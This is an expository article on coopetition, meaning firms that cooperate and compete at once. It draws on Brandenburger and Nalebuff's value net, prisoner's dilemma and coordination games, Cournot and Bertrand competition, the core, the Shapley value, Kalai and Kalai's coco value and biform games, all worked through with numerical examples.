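# Coopetition in game theory: how firms cooperate and compete at once, and when it lasts

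## Coopetition and the games used to describe it

Coopetition is a relationship in which firms create value together while competing with each other. In 2004, for example, Sony and Samsung Electronics set up S-LCD, a joint venture to develop and make liquid crystal display (LCD) panels for televisions. Sony contributed its skill in television sets, and Samsung its expertise in LCD technology. Each firm used the panels in its own televisions, which competed with the other's in the world market. *Nuances in the Interplay of Competition and Cooperation* (Gnyawali and Ryan Charleton, 2018) credits the venture with establishing LCD as the dominant standard for flat-screen televisions at the time.

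Their definition requires that firms compete and cooperate at the same time, and that they intend to create value, meaning benefits that would not otherwise exist. This intent separates coopetition from collusion, in which rivals cooperate to restrict competition for customers, for instance by fixing prices. A venture that loses money for everyone in it can still be coopetition, because the definition requires the firms to intend to create value, not to succeed.

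Without S-LCD, Sony and Samsung would have been only rivals, with no joint product and good reason to treat a customer won by one as lost to the other. Had they merged, a single owner would have collected both profits, with no need to divide them between firms. Coopetition is harder to distinguish from alternation, in which two firms might finish a research project, dissolve the partnership and only then start to compete. *The Interplay of Competition and Cooperation* (Hoffmann, Lavie and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this kind of sequence from pursuing both at once. The distinction depends partly on how long a "period" is, because firms commonly cooperate upstream, in research or production, and compete downstream, in sales and distribution, as *Coopetition* (Walley, 2007) describes. S-LCD counts as simultaneous because Sony and Samsung ran the panel venture while competing for television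 buyers.

A relationship is still coopetition when one unit of a company treats another firm as a partner and a second unit treats it as a competitor, because the company as a whole earns money from both roles. INSEAD Knowledge illustrates this split with Samsung, which supplies components to Apple in large quantities while the two compete for smartphone customers.

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define coopetition. In *Coopetition—Quo vadis?*, Bengtsson and Kock (2014) extended their earlier definition to cover vertical relationships, between buyers and suppliers, as well as horizontal ones, between sellers of similar products. Walley's definition is broader still and includes relationships between units within one firm, between employees, and even between a firm and its customers. Broader definitions make coopetition harder to distinguish from ordinary trade, since almost any two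 parties who trade also bargain over the price.

### Where the word came from

Several people coined the word independently. A January 1911 article, reprinted in Cherington's *Advertising as a Business Force* (1913), describes an early use by the Sealshipt Oyster System, which shipped oysters inland in sealed, refrigerated containers and sold them through about 35,000 dealers. Sealshipt told dealers in the same city that they were in "co-opetition, not in competition", and that their only competition was oysters sold from wooden tubs. Dealers also agreed to charge at least 25 per cent over cost, and the head of the business considered this price maintenance part of the policy. Sealshipt meant something closer to cooperation *instead of* competition, which is nearly the opposite of the modern sense.

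The word reappeared in computer networking in the 1980s. The idea suited that industry because hardware and software from rival companies had to work together on one network, according to *Ray Noorda*, The Independent's obituary of the head of the software company Novell. Walley found that the word's origin was disputed, with another writer claiming to have coined it in 1991.

*Co-opetition* (1996), by the game theorists Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff, made coopetition a subject of study. They objected to describing business as war. In *Co‐opetition*, an article drawn from the same ideas, Nalebuff and Brandenburger (1997) wrote that no one wins a price war in the end, though people expect victors and vanquished. They instead treated business as a game in which the total to be won is not fixed and firms can change the game as well as play it.

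Two of the book's devices became standard. The "value net" places a firm among its customers, suppliers, competitors and complementors. A complementor's product makes yours more valuable to the customer, as software does for a computer, while a competitor's makes it less valuable. PARTS is a checklist of the players, their added values (how much the total value would fall if a given player left), the rules, the tactics and the scope of the game. In one of the book's cases, Holland Sweetener challenged NutraSweet for the business of Coke and Pepsi. This gave the two buyers more bargaining power against NutraSweet, which then kept the contract. Brandenburger and Nalebuff advise a firm in Holland Sweetener's position to ask for payment before it bids, because the competition it supplies is valuable to the buyers.

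Armstrong (1997), in *Review of Co-opetition by Adam M. Brandenburger and Barry J. Nalebuff*, liked the book but thought many of its ideas were old, and complained that it relied on anecdotes of business success and failure. He had looked for evidence that game theory helps people predict what others will do and found none that addressed the question directly. He cited an earlier study of eight conflicts that he co-authored. People who acted out the roles predicted the outcome correctly in 63.6% of cases, compared with 18.2% for people who only thought about the problem. The comparison group was not made up of game theorists, so the study did not test game theory itself. His complaint about anecdotes still has force, because a game shows what follows from stated assumptions about payoffs and choices, not whether a real partnership meets those assumptions.

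### One scale or two dimensions

Lado, Boyd and Hanlon (1997), in *Competition, cooperation, and the search for economic rents*, treated competition and cooperation as distinct but related dimensions. A relationship can be high or low on each, which gives four combinations. This departed from what they described as the prevailing view, in which competition and cooperation are opposite ends of one scale and a relationship that moves towards one moves away from the other.

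The choice between a single scale and two axes matters most for pairs of firms in the middle of the scale. Two firms that hardly deal with each other and hardly compete sit at the midpoint, but so do two firms that run a joint factory and compete for every customer. On two axes these pairs lie in opposite corners, which seems right, since the second pair has far more to gain and lose. Bengtsson, Eriksson and Wincent (2010) make the same point about definitions in *Co‐opetition dynamics*, arguing that anyone who wants to explain how such a relationship changes has to analyse the cooperative and competitive interactions separately.

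Researchers who describe coopetition by its levels of cooperation and competition disagree about which combination is best. Santos and Baptista review several answers in *Coopetition within the Horizontal Relationship*. In 1994, Wilkinson and Young regarded high cooperation with low competition as ideal, and described relationships high in both as effective but quarrelsome. Bengtsson and colleagues favoured moderate levels of each, arguing that very close partners stop hearing anything new. Gnyawali and Ryan Charleton recommend that both be "moderately strong" and roughly balanced. Their argument is theoretical and draws on earlier research, and they do not specify how a manager would measure either level. Santos and Baptista's own nine case studies suggest that relationships between competitors move from one type to another over time.

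The single scale does capture some trade-off between cooperation and competition. Engineers lent to a joint project are not working on the firm's own product, and Gnyawali and Ryan Charleton accept that very strong competition makes mutual commitment hard to build. The two dimensions are therefore separate but not independent, and at the extremes one can crowd out the other.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

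Game theory offers a more exact way to describe cooperation and competition together. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers showing what each player gets for each combination of choices. Here the players are firms and the payoffs are their profits.

Suppose firms A and B have a joint project, and each can share its know-how with the project or withhold it. Each firm chooses without seeing the other's choice.

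| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B shares, A earns 6 by sharing and 8 by withholding. If B withholds, A earns 1 by sharing and 3 by withholding. Withholding earns A 2 more either way, and the same holds for B. So both withhold and earn 3 each, although both would have earned 6 by sharing.

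That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If one firm alone switched from withholding to sharing, its payoff would fall from 3 to 1. Mutual sharing is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from 6 to 8 by switching alone to withholding. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms can end up withholding without malice, even if they understand that mutual sharing would leave them better off.

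The table shows cooperation and competition as separate quantities. Each firm's payoff rises from 3 to 6 if both cooperate, and a firm can raise its own from 6 to 8 by defecting while its partner cooperates. A larger market for the joint product might raise the 6 to 7 and the 8 to 9, which would make cooperation more valuable but leave the gain from defecting at 2.

The analysis also depends heavily on the assumption that firms care about their own profit. Armstrong notes that managers often aim to beat their competitors, a goal that Brandenburger and Nalebuff advise against. To represent this goal, we can replace each payoff in the table with the firm's lead over its rival. Mutual sharing and mutual withholding are then both worth 0, so cooperation brings no gain even though the project itself is unchanged. A lone withholder gets 7 and its partner gets minus 7.

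### Games with and without binding agreements

The analysis so far belongs to non-cooperative game theory, which assumes that players cannot make binding agreements. Despite the name, players in a non-cooperative game may well cooperate, but only when it serves each of them at the moment of choice.

A contract can make sharing the better choice for each firm. Suppose A and B sign an agreement under which any firm that withholds pays a penalty of 3 to an outside party. A firm that withholds while its partner shares now gets 5, less than the 6 it would get by sharing. If both withhold, each gets 0, less than the 1 it would get by sharing alone. Any enforceable penalty above 2 has this effect. Enforcement is difficult because a court can check whether a firm delivered a machine much more easily than whether its engineers kept their best idea to themselves. Repeated dealings can sometimes replace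 a contract, if a firm that withholds today loses its partner's cooperation later.

Cooperative game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements. It leaves out individual moves and assigns each group of players a value, which is the most the group can secure for itself. In the example, A alone has a value of 3, because it can get at least that much by withholding, whatever B does. The same is true of B. Together they have a value of 12. The surplus, the value they create together beyond what they would create separately, is 12 minus 6, or 6. The firms must then divide the 12, and neither will accept less than 3. The core is the set of divisions that no firm or group could improve on by acting alone.

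Analysts use cooperative game theory to work out how much value a partnership has to divide and who can claim it. They use non-cooperative game theory to work out whether the firms will actually do what creates that value.

### When sharing is already an equilibrium

Firms can fail to cooperate even when the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that withholds while the other shares might get 4 instead of the 8 in the table, for example when the know-how is useless unless both halves are in place, as with two products that must connect to the same network. A now does better by sharing if B shares (6 against 4), but still does better by withholding if B withholds (3 against 1). There are two Nash equilibria, one in which both share and one in which both withhold.

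This is a coordination game, in which the obstacle is each firm's doubt that the other will share. A should share if it thinks the chance that B will share is above one half; at exactly one half, both choices give A an average of 3.5. An announcement, a visible investment or a meeting of engineers may be enough to remove the doubt, because a firm that expects its partner to share does best by sharing too. In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement would not help, because A would earn more by withholding even if it believed B's promise to share. Alliance managers can waste a lot of effort on building trust when the payoffs are the problem, or on penalties when the partners only need to know each other's plans.

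### Competing in quantities and in prices

The payoffs in a table for rival firms come largely from the market in which both sell. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of that market, firms choose quantities and the price adjusts until everything sells. In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, firms choose prices and customers buy from the cheaper firm.

In Cournot competition, suppose the price is 130 minus the total quantity and each unit costs 10 to make. If B makes *q* units, A's profit is greatest when A makes (120 − *q*)/2. When each firm makes 40, neither can earn more by changing only its own quantity. The price is then 50, and each firm earns (50 − 10) × 40 = 1,600.

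Now suppose each firm has a piece of know-how that would cut the *other* firm's unit cost from 10 to 4. Working out the Cournot equilibrium for each case gives these profits:

- If both share, each makes 42 units and earns 1,764.
- If neither shares, each earns 1,600, as before.
- If only one shares, the firm that withheld has the lower cost and earns 1,936, while the firm that shared earns 1,444.

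The order of the payoffs is the same as in the table of 6, 3, 8 and 1, so ordinary market competition has produced a prisoner's dilemma. Customers have a stake in it too, since mutual sharing lowers the price from 50 to 46. (Had the firms colluded by cutting output to 30 each, they would have earned 1,800 apiece and the price would have risen to 70.)

Under Bertrand competition with identical products, mutual sharing of the same know-how adds nothing to either firm's profit. Firms with equal costs undercut each other until the price equals the unit cost. The price is 10 without sharing and 4 with mutual sharing, but profits are zero in both cases because customers receive the entire saving. A firm that withholds while its partner shares can charge just under 10, take the whole market of about 120 units and earn about 720. Sharing therefore never raises a firm's own profit, and a firm that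 shares when its partner does gives up that 720. This result is extreme because the products are identical. When customers have some attachment to one brand, a small price cut no longer captures the whole market, prices stay above cost, and sharing can again raise profits.

So whether two rivals should pool what they know depends on how they compete afterwards, as well as on how good the joint project is. Gnyawali and Ryan Charleton add that the problem is sharper between rivals than between firms that don't compete, because competitors face similar markets and develop similar resources, so each can use the other's knowledge quickly and with little further investment. That makes a rival an unusually good partner, but also unusually able to exploit any knowledge that leaks. Any account of coopetition therefore has to explain what makes cooperation worth more than separate action and what keeps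 each firm from taking the gain and leaving.

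## How complementary contributions create a surplus and who can claim it

Cooperation is worth more than separate action when the firms' contributions are complementary. Write V({A}) for the most value firm A can secure alone, and V({A, B}) for the most A and B can create together. Their contributions are complementary when V({A, B}) is greater than V({A}) + V({B}), and the difference is the surplus. In the know-how game with payoffs of 6, 3, 8 and 1, the surplus was 12 − (3 + 3), or 6. (Models of dependence between partners represent the same idea with a synergy term.)

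Economists also use "complementarity" for a different property, in which extra investment by one firm raises the return on the other's investment. A partnership can create a surplus without having this property. Suppose firms A and B each pay 10 a year for a warehouse, and one warehouse could hold both firms' stock. Sharing it creates a surplus of 10 a year. If A then spends money on faster delivery, its profit might rise by 4 whether or not B improves its own delivery. With a chip maker and a software firm, by contrast, a faster chip might add 2 to the total value they create if they keep the old software, but 7 with new software written to use the chip.

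Firms that share a warehouse only have to agree on how to split the rent. A chip maker and a software firm with complementary investments also have to guess what the other will invest, because each firm's best choice depends on the other's. Complementary investments don't guarantee a surplus, because the two firms may still earn more apart if working together is expensive enough.

### Added value and the core

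Brandenburger and Nalebuff's value net helps managers look for partners with whom their firm could create a surplus. Complementors are the easiest to overlook, since a firm may never buy from or sell to them.

Brandenburger and Nalebuff use a firm's added value to work out how much of the total it can claim. Added value is the total with the firm present minus the total without it. Their article *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, in strategy+business, applies this to the glass in a laptop screen. A laptop can't be made without glass, so glass as a material has as much added value as the laptop itself. But several firms make the glass, and a computer maker that lost one of them would buy from another, so any single glass maker's added value is a few pennies per computer. A maker whose glass broke slightly less often might add dollars per computer.

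In the core, a firm can get no more than its added value. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, traces the idea of the core to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. Brandenburger and Stuart brought this limit into the study of business strategy in *Value-Based Business Strategy* (1996), and their paper *Biform Games* (2004) contains a short proof. Let N be the set of all players.

1. In any core division, the players other than firm *i* together get at least V(N without *i*), because otherwise they would do better to leave and create that much among themselves.
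2. All the payoffs add up to V(N), so firm *i* gets at most V(N) − V(N without *i*), which is its added value.

With only two firms, A's added value is the total minus B's outside option, which is what B would earn if the partnership ended. In the know-how game, each firm's added value is 12 − 3 = 9. The two added values always sum to the total plus the surplus, here 12 + 6 = 18, so the firms cannot both receive 9 from a total of 12.

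Brandenburger and Stuart prove that if the players' added values sum to the total value, and the core is not empty, the core contains only one division, which gives every player its added value. With two firms, the added values sum to the total only if the surplus is zero. Any surplus that makes a two-firm partnership worthwhile therefore also leaves the firms something to bargain over. In the know-how game, A could end up with anything from 3 to 9.

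The range widens as more players become indispensable. *Cooperative Game Theory* (Präntare, 2019) gives an example from the economist Matt Jackson in which a group creates a value of 1 if everyone takes part and nothing if anyone is missing. Every player's added value is then 1. If a product needs ten patents from ten owners, each owner can truthfully say that the whole product depends on its patent, but at most one owner can be paid the product's full value.

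### The card game

Brandenburger used a card game with his Harvard students to show how bargaining power depends on who needs whom. He kept the 26 black cards from a pack and gave each of 26 students one red card, according to strategy+business' review of *Co-opetition*. His dean offered $100 for every pair of one black and one red card. The students had to bargain individually.

The 26 pairs are worth $2,600 in total. Without Brandenburger there are no pairs, so his added value is $2,600. If one student leaves, there is one pair fewer, so each student's added value is $100. The core allows any price for a red card between $0 and $100. The review assumes an even split of each deal, which is reasonable because each side needs the other equally to make a pair. Brandenburger then gets $1,300 and each student gets $50.

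With three fewer black cards, the total falls to $2,300. If one student leaves, the other 25 can still complete all 23 pairs, so every student's added value is zero. No student can get more than their added value in the core, so Brandenburger gets the whole $2,300. That is $1,000 more than he gets under the even split, although the total is $300 smaller.

To see why, suppose 23 students had each agreed to sell for $50. The other three would be left with worthless cards, so any of them would be willing to sell for $40. The student who lost a deal this way would then offer $30, and the price would keep falling. The review reports only that the holder of the black cards gains bargaining power, but the amounts follow from the definition of added value and the proof above.

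A price of exactly zero is an extreme prediction. Removing just one card would also produce it, with $2,500 going to Brandenburger. Real students might refuse a dollar out of annoyance, and playing 26 people off against each other takes time. The prediction also depends heavily on the ban on group bargaining. If the students in the 23-card game appointed a single negotiator, Brandenburger and the negotiator would need each other equally, and an even split would give him $1,150, less than he would have received by keeping all his cards.

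### A ceiling without a floor

Removing the cards lowered Brandenburger's own added value from $2,600 to $2,300, but it raised the least he could get in the core from nothing to $2,300. A manager who looked only at the firm's own added value would have thought the move a mistake.

*Competitive Intensity and Its Two-Sided Effect on the Boundaries of Firm Performance* generalizes this criticism. Added value accounts for how competition for a firm's trading partners limits the most the firm can get, but not for how competition for the firm itself sets the least it can get.

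An example with three firms separates the two effects. Suppose A owns a chip design and B owns a factory. Together they can earn 60, but neither earns anything alone. A's added value is 60, and in the core it can get anything from 0 to 60. Then C builds an identical factory, though A needs only one. A's added value is still 60, but A now receives all of it because B and C undercut each other for the work. C adds nothing to the total and earns nothing, yet its presence can move as much as 60 from B to A. Coke and Pepsi benefited in a similar way when Holland Sweetener challenged NutraSweet.

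If C's factory were worse and could earn only 20 with A's design, A would be sure of 20 and would bargain with B over the other 40. In all three cases A's added value is 60.

The core covers both kinds of competition, but the same paper describes it as hard to interpret and impractical to use with data. The paper proposes several measures of competitive intensity that are meant to improve on added value while being simpler than the core.

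### The Shapley value

The core often leaves a range of possible divisions. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that always selects one. Imagine the players arriving one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the group already there. For the chip design and the two identical factories, the six possible orders are:

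| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **10** | **10** |

With *n* players, we can get the same answer without listing every order. For each group S that contains player *i*, we multiply V(S) − V(S without *i*) by (|S| − 1)! × (*n* − |S|)! / *n*!, where |S| is the number of players in S, and add up the results.

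The core gives A all 60, while the Shapley value gives it 40. The Shapley division is outside the core because A and B together receive 50, and they could earn 60 by leaving C out. The Shapley division would be in the core if using both factories raised the total to 90. A would then receive 50 and each factory 20, so A and either factory would together receive 70, more than the 60 they could earn without the other factory.

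Shapley argued that the rule was fair. Serrano lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets: the players share out the whole total, players who contribute the same to every group get the same, a player who contributes nothing to any group gets nothing, and each player's share in two games added together is the sum of its shares in the separate games. C gets 10 because it would add 60 to A if B were not there, even though it adds nothing when B is already there.

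Under the Shapley value, Brandenburger no longer gains by removing cards from the card game. He is equally likely to arrive after any number of students from 0 to 26, and he adds $100 for each student already there, up to the number of cards he holds. His average contribution is $1,300 with 26 cards and about $1,278 with 23. Removing three cards therefore costs him about $22, whereas under the core he gained $1,000 over the even split. Brandenburger and Stuart note that the core and the Shapley value can give very different predictions for a monopolist choosing its capacity, which is essentially what the holder of the black cards is doing.

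So it matters which kind of bargaining a firm is in. Serrano describes procedures that lead to the core and to the Shapley value. In one by Perry and Reny, anyone can propose a group and a division of what that group can create at any time. If all the group's members accept, they leave with their shares. This leads to the core, because a factory with no contract can always make A a better offer. In a procedure by Hart and Mas-Colell, a randomly chosen player proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone else accepts. If anyone refuses, there is some chance that the proposer drops out with nothing, taking its resources out of the total. This leads to the Shapley value, at least if players' strategies do not depend on the history of the talks.

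The first procedure resembles suppliers bidding for a contract, while the second is closer to partners who have already committed to one negotiation and fear it will fail. A manager who plans a shortage based on the card game assumes the first procedure, and may be disappointed if the customers insist on settling everything in one negotiation.

### When no division is stable

Sometimes the core is empty, meaning that no division of the total is stable. Suppose any two of three rivals can run a research project worth 60, all three together can run one worth 80, and one firm alone can do nothing. Adding the third firm raises the total by 20, so its contribution complements the pair's. For a division to be stable, each pair must receive at least the 60 it could earn without the third firm. Each firm belongs to two pairs, so adding the three requirements counts every firm's share twice. Twice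 the total must therefore be at least 180, so the total must be at least 90, but the three firms together produce only 80.

With equal shares, each firm gets about 26.7, but two of them can leave and take 30 each. The third can then offer one of those two 35 and keep 25, and that deal is just as easy to break. Serrano describes an empty core as a sign that any agreement is fragile. The Shapley value still exists here, at about 26.7 each, but it doesn't stop two firms from leaving. The three firms would need an exit penalty, or some other commitment made before the bargaining, to stay together in the larger project.

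Complementarity alone guarantees a stable division between two firms, but not among three. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the core is never empty under a stronger form of complementarity, in which a player always adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. The research project does not meet this condition, because a firm adds 60 when it joins one partner but only 20 when it joins two.

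### Splitting a game into a shared part and an opposed part

The core and the Shapley value both start from the value of each group, which leaves out most of the detail about what each firm can do to the other. The economist Ehud Kalai and the computer scientist Adam Kalai start from the payoff table instead. Their cooperative-competitive value, or "coco value", applies to two players who can sign binding agreements and pay each other. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2013) found that under those conditions, all the major solutions that let players choose their threats give the same answer.

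Take this game, in which the row firm's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 4 | 1, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 8, 0 | 3, 2 |

The row firm does better with Bottom whatever the column firm does, and the column firm does better with Right. The Nash equilibrium is therefore Bottom and Right, which gives them 3 and 2, although Top and Left would give them a total of 10.

Calculating the coco value involves splitting each pair of payoffs into two numbers. The first is their average, which both firms receive in the shared part of the game. The second is half the amount by which the row firm's payoff exceeds the column firm's, which the row firm wins and the column firm loses in the opposed part.

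| | Shared part: Left | Shared part: Right | Opposed part: Left | Opposed part: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| **Bottom** | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

In the shared part, the firms want the same thing, and the best they can do is 5 each. In the opposed part, the row firm can guarantee itself 0.5 by choosing Bottom, and the column firm can hold the row firm to 0.5 by choosing Right. Adding the parts gives 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 for the row firm and 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 for the column firm. To get these payoffs, the firms agree to play Top and Left, which gives the row firm 6 and the column firm 4, and the row firm then pays the column firm 0.5. They use the opposed part only to calculate this payment and never play it.

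Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show how a side payment can help two hot-dog sellers. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first seller earns $3 per customer and the second $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first took the beach and the second the airport, but the second would then make only $80. The coco value is $440 and $240, so the first seller pays the second $160 to go to the airport. Without side payments, John Nash's bargaining solution has the two toss a coin for the beach, and they average $420 and $140. Their combined earnings are then $120 lower, because half the time the less profitable seller serves the bigger crowd.

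The coco value also rewards the ability to do harm. Suppose A earns 4 and B earns 6, and A could spend 1 on a campaign that would wipe out B's profit, leaving them with 3 and 0. A would lose by running the campaign, so in equilibrium it doesn't. In the opposed part, though, the campaign raises A's result from −1 to 1.5. The coco value becomes 6.5 for A and 3.5 for B, so B pays A 2.5 for leaving it alone. This fits one of the Kalais' axioms, that an additional option never lowers a player's value, and *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) acknowledges that a player's coco value can be below its equilibrium payoff. The coco value seems doubtful as a forecast of what rivals would agree to whenever nobody would carry out the threat, because B might refuse to pay.

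The coco value also requires a binding agreement, because each firm in the worked table would gain by breaking it (the row firm by moving to Bottom, the column firm by moving to Right). Payoffs have to be transferable, so that a dollar lost by one firm is worth exactly a dollar to the other. This rules out firms that care about risk or want a technology they can't buy for cash. Extending the coco value beyond two players is complicated, because the opposed part no longer has a simple solution when three parties are each trying to beat the other two.

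Private information adds a further difficulty. In a second version of the hot-dog game, one seller has a perfect weather forecast but earns 20 cents per hot dog, while the other has no forecast and earns $2. Acting separately, they expect to earn $98.30 in total. If the first seller shares the forecast and they choose locations together, they expect $182, and the coco value gives the forecaster $55, compared with the $10.30 it would have earned separately. The Kalais get the forecaster to report honestly by having the sellers split the joint profit equally before the compensating payment. But this requires checking what each seller earned or could have earned, and firms can seldom see a rival's accounts in that much detail.

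### Whether complementarity explains cooperation

When two firms' contributions are complementary, so that V({A, B}) > V({A}) + V({B}), some division of the total would leave both better off than working alone. This doesn't imply that they will cooperate, because V({A, B}) is what the firms *could* create by choosing well together, whether or not either would make those choices. In the know-how game, the surplus never appears unless a binding agreement stops the firms from withholding know-how.

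Firms can miss a surplus even when they have nothing to bargain over. In an example by Brandenburger and Stuart, three firms choose between an old technology standard and a new one. The new standard costs each firm 1 more, and it is worth 2 more if at least two firms adopt it. If all three keep the old standard they get 2 each, and if all three switch they get 3 each. In both cases the core contains only one division of the total. But a firm that switches alone gets 1, so keeping the old standard is a Nash equilibrium, as is switching together, and the total can stay at 6 instead of reaching 9.

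Bargaining can also fail when the firms disagree about shares. If two firms have 12 to divide, each may sincerely believe it deserves 7, and each has a reason to exaggerate its outside option. Even if they expect to agree eventually, a firm that pays for an investment before they agree may have to share the return with a partner that paid nothing.

The inequality can also hold when the firms have no complementary skills, if we count only profits. In the earlier Cournot example, collusion created a "surplus" of this kind by raising the firms' combined profit by 400. Brandenburger and Stuart define value created to include suppliers and buyers as well as firms. By that definition, the collusion destroyed value, since customers lost 1,400 while the firms gained 400.

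Complementarity is also hard to measure. While a partnership is running, nobody observes what the partners would have earned apart, so researchers have to estimate V({A}) and V({B}). A researcher who infers complementarity from two firms' cooperation has assumed that complementarity explains the cooperation without testing it. It would be better to estimate the surplus from information available before the deal, such as each firm's patents or plant capacity, and then look at pairs that never became partners despite a large estimated surplus.

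## Effort spent on enlarging the total and on securing a share

So far, the value that each group of firms can create has been treated as fixed, but firms also spend money to change it. A firm can spend to enlarge the total or to increase its own share, and spending to increase its share can reduce the total.

Two models describe the choice between enlarging the total and securing a share. In a biform game, which Brandenburger and Stuart described in *Management Science* in 2007, firms make their strategic moves first and bargain afterwards. In the model in *Value Creation and Value Appropriation in Innovative Coopetition Projects* (Chiambaretto, Maurice and Willinger, 2020), each partner divides a single budget between creating value and capturing it, and the partners never bargain.

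### Moves first, bargaining second

A biform game works like this:

1. Each firm chooses a move, such as building a factory or launching a product. No contract covers this choice.
2. Each combination of moves leads to a different cooperative game, with its own value for every group of players.
3. The core of that game gives each player a range, from the least it could get to the most.
4. Each player has a confidence index *c* between 0 and 1, and values its range at *c* × (the most) + (1 − *c*) × (the least).
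5. These numbers fill an ordinary payoff table, which we can solve for its Nash equilibria.

A firm with an index near 1 expects to win nearly everything that competition leaves open to bargaining. The index has no effect when the core contains only one division. Brandenburger and Stuart give an example with two firms, which can each make two units at no cost, and three buyers, who each want one unit. Buyers would pay 4 for the current product and 7 for a new one, which costs a firm 5 to develop. If neither firm develops it, there are more units than buyers, so both firms earn nothing. If one does, competition still leaves each buyer with a gain of 4, but the innovator keeps the extra 3 on each of its two units and earns 1 after the development cost. If both do, competition passes the extra 3 to the buyers, and each firm loses the 5 it spent. In equilibrium exactly one firm innovates, but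 each would like to be that firm, so both may develop the product and lose money.

### The branded ingredient

In another of their examples, a supplier can provide an essential input to only one of two firms, at a cost of 1. Buyers would pay 9 for firm 1's product and 3 for firm 2's. The supplier and firm 1 can create 9 − 1 = 8 of value together. Firm 2 would pay up to 3 for the input, so in the core, the supplier gets at least 3 − 1 = 2 and at most 8. Firm 1 gets the rest, between 0 and 6.

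The supplier can also spend 1 on putting its logo on the firms' products. This raises what buyers would pay for firm 2's product from 3 to 7 but doesn't change what they would pay for firm 1's. Firm 2 would now pay up to 7 for the input. After the costs of the input and the logo, the supplier gets between 5 and 7, and firm 1 gets between 0 and 2.

The supplier values its position at 8*c* + 2(1 − *c*), or 2 + 6*c*, without the logo and at 5 + 2*c* with it. The supplier does better with the logo when *c* is below 3/4, so only a very confident supplier would do without it. Firm 1 makes the sale either way, for the same price of 9, but the logo reduces the net total from 8 to 7. Firm 2 would never buy the improvement itself, because it would still lose the input to firm 1. The supplier gains because the logo makes firm 2 a more credible alternative customer.

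Brandenburger and Stuart connect the example to Intel Inside, a campaign that the chip maker Intel started in 1990. Intel paid part of computer makers' advertising costs if they displayed its logo, and had spent $500 million on the campaign by 1993. IBM and Compaq, two of the largest computer makers, left in 1994. IBM said it left because it wanted to stress what made its computers different, as firm 1 in the example should also want to do. Compaq returned in 1996 and IBM in 1997. The episode fits the game, but we can't tell from it how much of Intel's gain came from bargaining and how much from buyers who valued the logo.

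### When self-interest also maximizes the total

Brandenburger and Stuart prove that every Nash equilibrium of a biform game gives the largest possible total if the cores are not empty and three conditions hold:

- **Adding Up:** after any combination of moves, the players' added values sum to the total.
- **No Externalities:** a player's move doesn't change what the other players could create without it.
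- **No Coordination:** whether a player's move raises or lowers the total doesn't depend on the other players' moves.

The proof starts from Adding Up, under which each player gets exactly its added value, the total minus what the others could create without it. Under No Externalities, a player's own move can't change what the others could create without it, so the player gains from a move only if the total rises. So no single player can raise the total by switching moves at an equilibrium. Under No Coordination, a switch that doesn't raise the total at the equilibrium doesn't raise it from any other combination of moves, so several players switching one after another can't raise it either.

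The branded-ingredient game fails the Adding Up condition. Before the supplier buys the logo, its added value is 8 and firm 1's is 6, although the total is only 8. That leaves 6 to bargain over, and the supplier spends money on the logo to improve its bargaining position.

Negative advertising violates the No Externalities condition. Suppose three firms each have one unit to sell at no cost, and two buyers would each pay 2 for any of them. The total is 4, and all of it goes to the buyers because there are more sellers than buyers. Firm 1 then runs a campaign that lowers what buyers would pay for the other two firms' products to 1. The total falls to 3, but firm 1 now earns 1. Without firm 1, the other firms and the buyers could have created 4 before the campaign but only 2 after it, and firm 1 bears none of that loss.

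The choice between technology standards in the previous section violates the No Coordination condition. A firm that switches to the new standard lowers the total from 6 to 5 if the other two keep the old one, but raises it from 6 to 9 if they have already switched. The game therefore has equilibria with totals of 6 and 9. The better one exists because Adding Up and No Externalities still hold, and together they make any outcome with the largest total an equilibrium.

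The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the innovation game, exactly one firm innovates in equilibrium, which gives the largest possible total, 13, even though Adding Up and No Coordination both fail.

Adding Up is the hardest condition for partners to meet. As the previous section showed, two firms' added values sum to more than the total whenever there is a surplus, so any two-firm partnership worth having fails the condition. Suppose firm U must spend 4 before it can work with firm D, and together they would then create 7, for a net gain of 3. U could end up with anything from a loss of 4 to a gain of 3, depending on how they split the 7, so it invests only if its confidence index is above 4/7. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A second firm able to take D's place would help, because U could then be sure of a better price.

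### Objections to the confidence index

The confidence index is subjective, and partners' expectations needn't be compatible. If the supplier and firm 1 both have an index of 0.7 before the logo, the supplier expects 6.2 and firm 1 expects 4.2. Together they expect 10.4 from a total of 8. Brandenburger and Stuart see no logical problem in this, since people do disagree about how good they are at bargaining. A supplier that is confident enough to go without the logo may then get less than the 5 it could have secured.

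Sometimes no set of fixed indices is consistent. Suppose that any two of three firms, or all three, might end up bargaining over how to divide a total. For expectations to match in the two-firm bargains, each pair's indices must sum to 1, so each index must be one half. In the three-firm bargain, the firms then together expect one and a half times the total. Brandenburger and Stuart show that the problem disappears if a player can have a different index for each bargain. But the model then loses most of its predictive power, because someone who can choose the indices afterwards can explain a great many moves.

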